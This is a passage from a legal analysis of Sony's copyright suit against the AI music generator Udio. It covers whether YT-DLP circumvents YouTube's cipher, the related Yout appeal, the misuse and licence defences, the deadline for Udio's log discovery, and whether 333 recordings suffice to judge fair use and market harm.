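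That is a strong answer to Udio's point about free streaming, but Sony must also prove that YT-DLP bypassed the cipher. In an earlier New York case, a company that entered a website with someone else's password had not circumvented anything, because it used the lock as designed, though without permission. Saylor said YT-DLP might likewise use a key that YouTube issues, avoid the cipher altogether, or do something in between.

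YT-DLP's code is public, so experts can examine how it works. It generally reads the code that YouTube sends to every visitor's browser and uses it to work out the file's address. Udio can argue that this amounts to using a key that YouTube gives to everyone. Sony can answer that YouTube gives the key to its own player, not to a downloading program, much as the studios gave theirs only to makers of licensed DVD players. The DVD comparison seems to favour Sony, but Udio's argument is a serious one.

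A higher court may decide the question first. Yout, a stream-ripping website, sued the Recording Industry Association of America in 2020 to establish that its service was legal. It lost in a Connecticut federal court in 2022 and appealed to the Second Circuit. Yout argues that videos anyone can watch in a browser have no access restriction, while the association says the right to watch a stream doesn't include a right to the music file (Van der Sar, 2025, *Yout and RIAA Clash in Court Over YouTube's Alleged Copyright Barriers*).

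Udio and Suno intervened in that appeal in October 2025, arguing that the Connecticut court had blurred the line between access and copying (Complete Music Update, 2025). The appeal was still pending in the spring of 2026, when Yout argued that the Supreme Court's ruling for Cox supported its position (TorrentFreak, *Yout.com Hopes Supreme Court's Cox Ruling Helps Its Case; RIAA Disagrees*). The Second Circuit does not appear to have ruled since. Hellerstein declined to guess the outcome but said both sides could raise it later. A ruling that the cipher controls only copying would probably end Sony's circumvention claim.

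If the cipher controls access, Udio may be liable even if it wins on fair use. The labels cite *Green v. Department of Justice* (2024), in which a federal appeals court in Washington said that fair use has never guaranteed people access to a work by the technique they prefer. Sony would still have to show which of the 333 recordings Udio took from YouTube.

### Copyright misuse and other defences

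Udio also accuses Sony of copyright misuse. A defendant can prove misuse by showing that the copyright owner broke antitrust law, illegally extended its monopoly in some other way, or violated the public policies behind copyright. If Udio proved misuse, the court would refuse to enforce the copyrights until the misuse ended, even if it had not harmed Udio.

This defence could defeat the infringement claims, but in its 2026 answer Udio alleges "anticompetitive activities" with almost no detail. Suno has pleaded the same sentence since 2024, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno admits it obtained YouTube audio to train its AI*. Udio would need evidence of particular agreements or conduct, and its licences with Universal and Warner make it harder to argue that the major labels are jointly shutting AI companies out. Fair use looks like a much more promising defence.

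Udio also argues that Sony has no standing to bring the circumvention claim, because the law allows only people injured by the circumvention to sue. The objection is understandable, since the encryption belongs to YouTube, but Sony can say that the encryption protected its recordings. Udio also claims it had an express or implied licence. That will be difficult to show if Udio means that the labels gave permission by posting music on YouTube, because the labels say YouTube's terms generally prohibit unauthorised use.

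### The schedule

Document production was due to close on August 25, 2026, but Udio has until December 18 to hand over the sample of its prompt and output logs. Boles, who reported the December deadline, does not say which order set it or how large the sample is.

The logs could affect both of the main fair use factors. Frequent requests for a named artist would support Sony's claim that Udio serves the same purpose as ordinary records, while personal songs, jokes and experiments would support Udio's account. The logs might also show whether the models reproduce parts of their training data. In a lawsuit filed on December 4, an independent musician who performs as Zanther alleged that a request naming only him produced a track in which about 30 seconds substantially copied one of his choruses.

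If Sony found such copying in the logs, it might want to sue over Udio's output as well. But it would probably need the judge's permission to amend its complaint again, and the judge has already refused one late change.

Press reports give no date for the expected summary judgment motions on fair use. A ruling before spring 2027 seems unlikely, because experts will need time to study the logs and each side will then have to answer the other's arguments. If the companies disagree about important facts such as lost sales, Hellerstein may need a jury to resolve them first.

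### Are 333 recordings enough?

The court could decide from a single recording whether the cipher controls access and whether YT-DLP bypasses it, since the answers to these circumvention questions do not depend on which song Udio downloaded. The same is broadly true of the first three fair use factors, because Udio allegedly copied every recording in full, for the same purpose and through the same process.

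Market harm varies more from one recording to another, but courts can assess it without a complete list of works. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), which concerned a rap parody of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman", the Supreme Court told judges to consider what would happen if conduct like the defendant's became widespread. Hellerstein can therefore look beyond the harm that Udio alone has done to the 333 recordings. He limited the works for which Sony can recover damages in this case, but Sony can still offer evidence about the wider music market and the scale of Udio's copying.

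The choice of recordings could still affect the result. The labels' original list of 1,670 covered fewer than 100 artists, and the examples in their complaint are mostly hits. Famous recordings are good evidence of licensing value and make imitations easy to recognise, but they may be poor evidence of dilution. Chhabria suggested that AI novels would probably do little damage to sales of Agatha Christie's books but might stop readers from discovering the next Agatha Christie. By the same reasoning, Udio's output may barely affect demand for "All I Want for Christmas Is You" while making it much harder for a new Sony artist to find an audience.

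Sony can reduce that problem with market-wide data or testimony about lesser-known artists. Neither requires ownership documents for 30,000 more recordings. The 333 recordings are enough for a fair decision on both main issues, as long as Hellerstein lets Sony present that evidence and does not use the sales of a few hundred well-known records to measure harm to Sony's whole catalogue.
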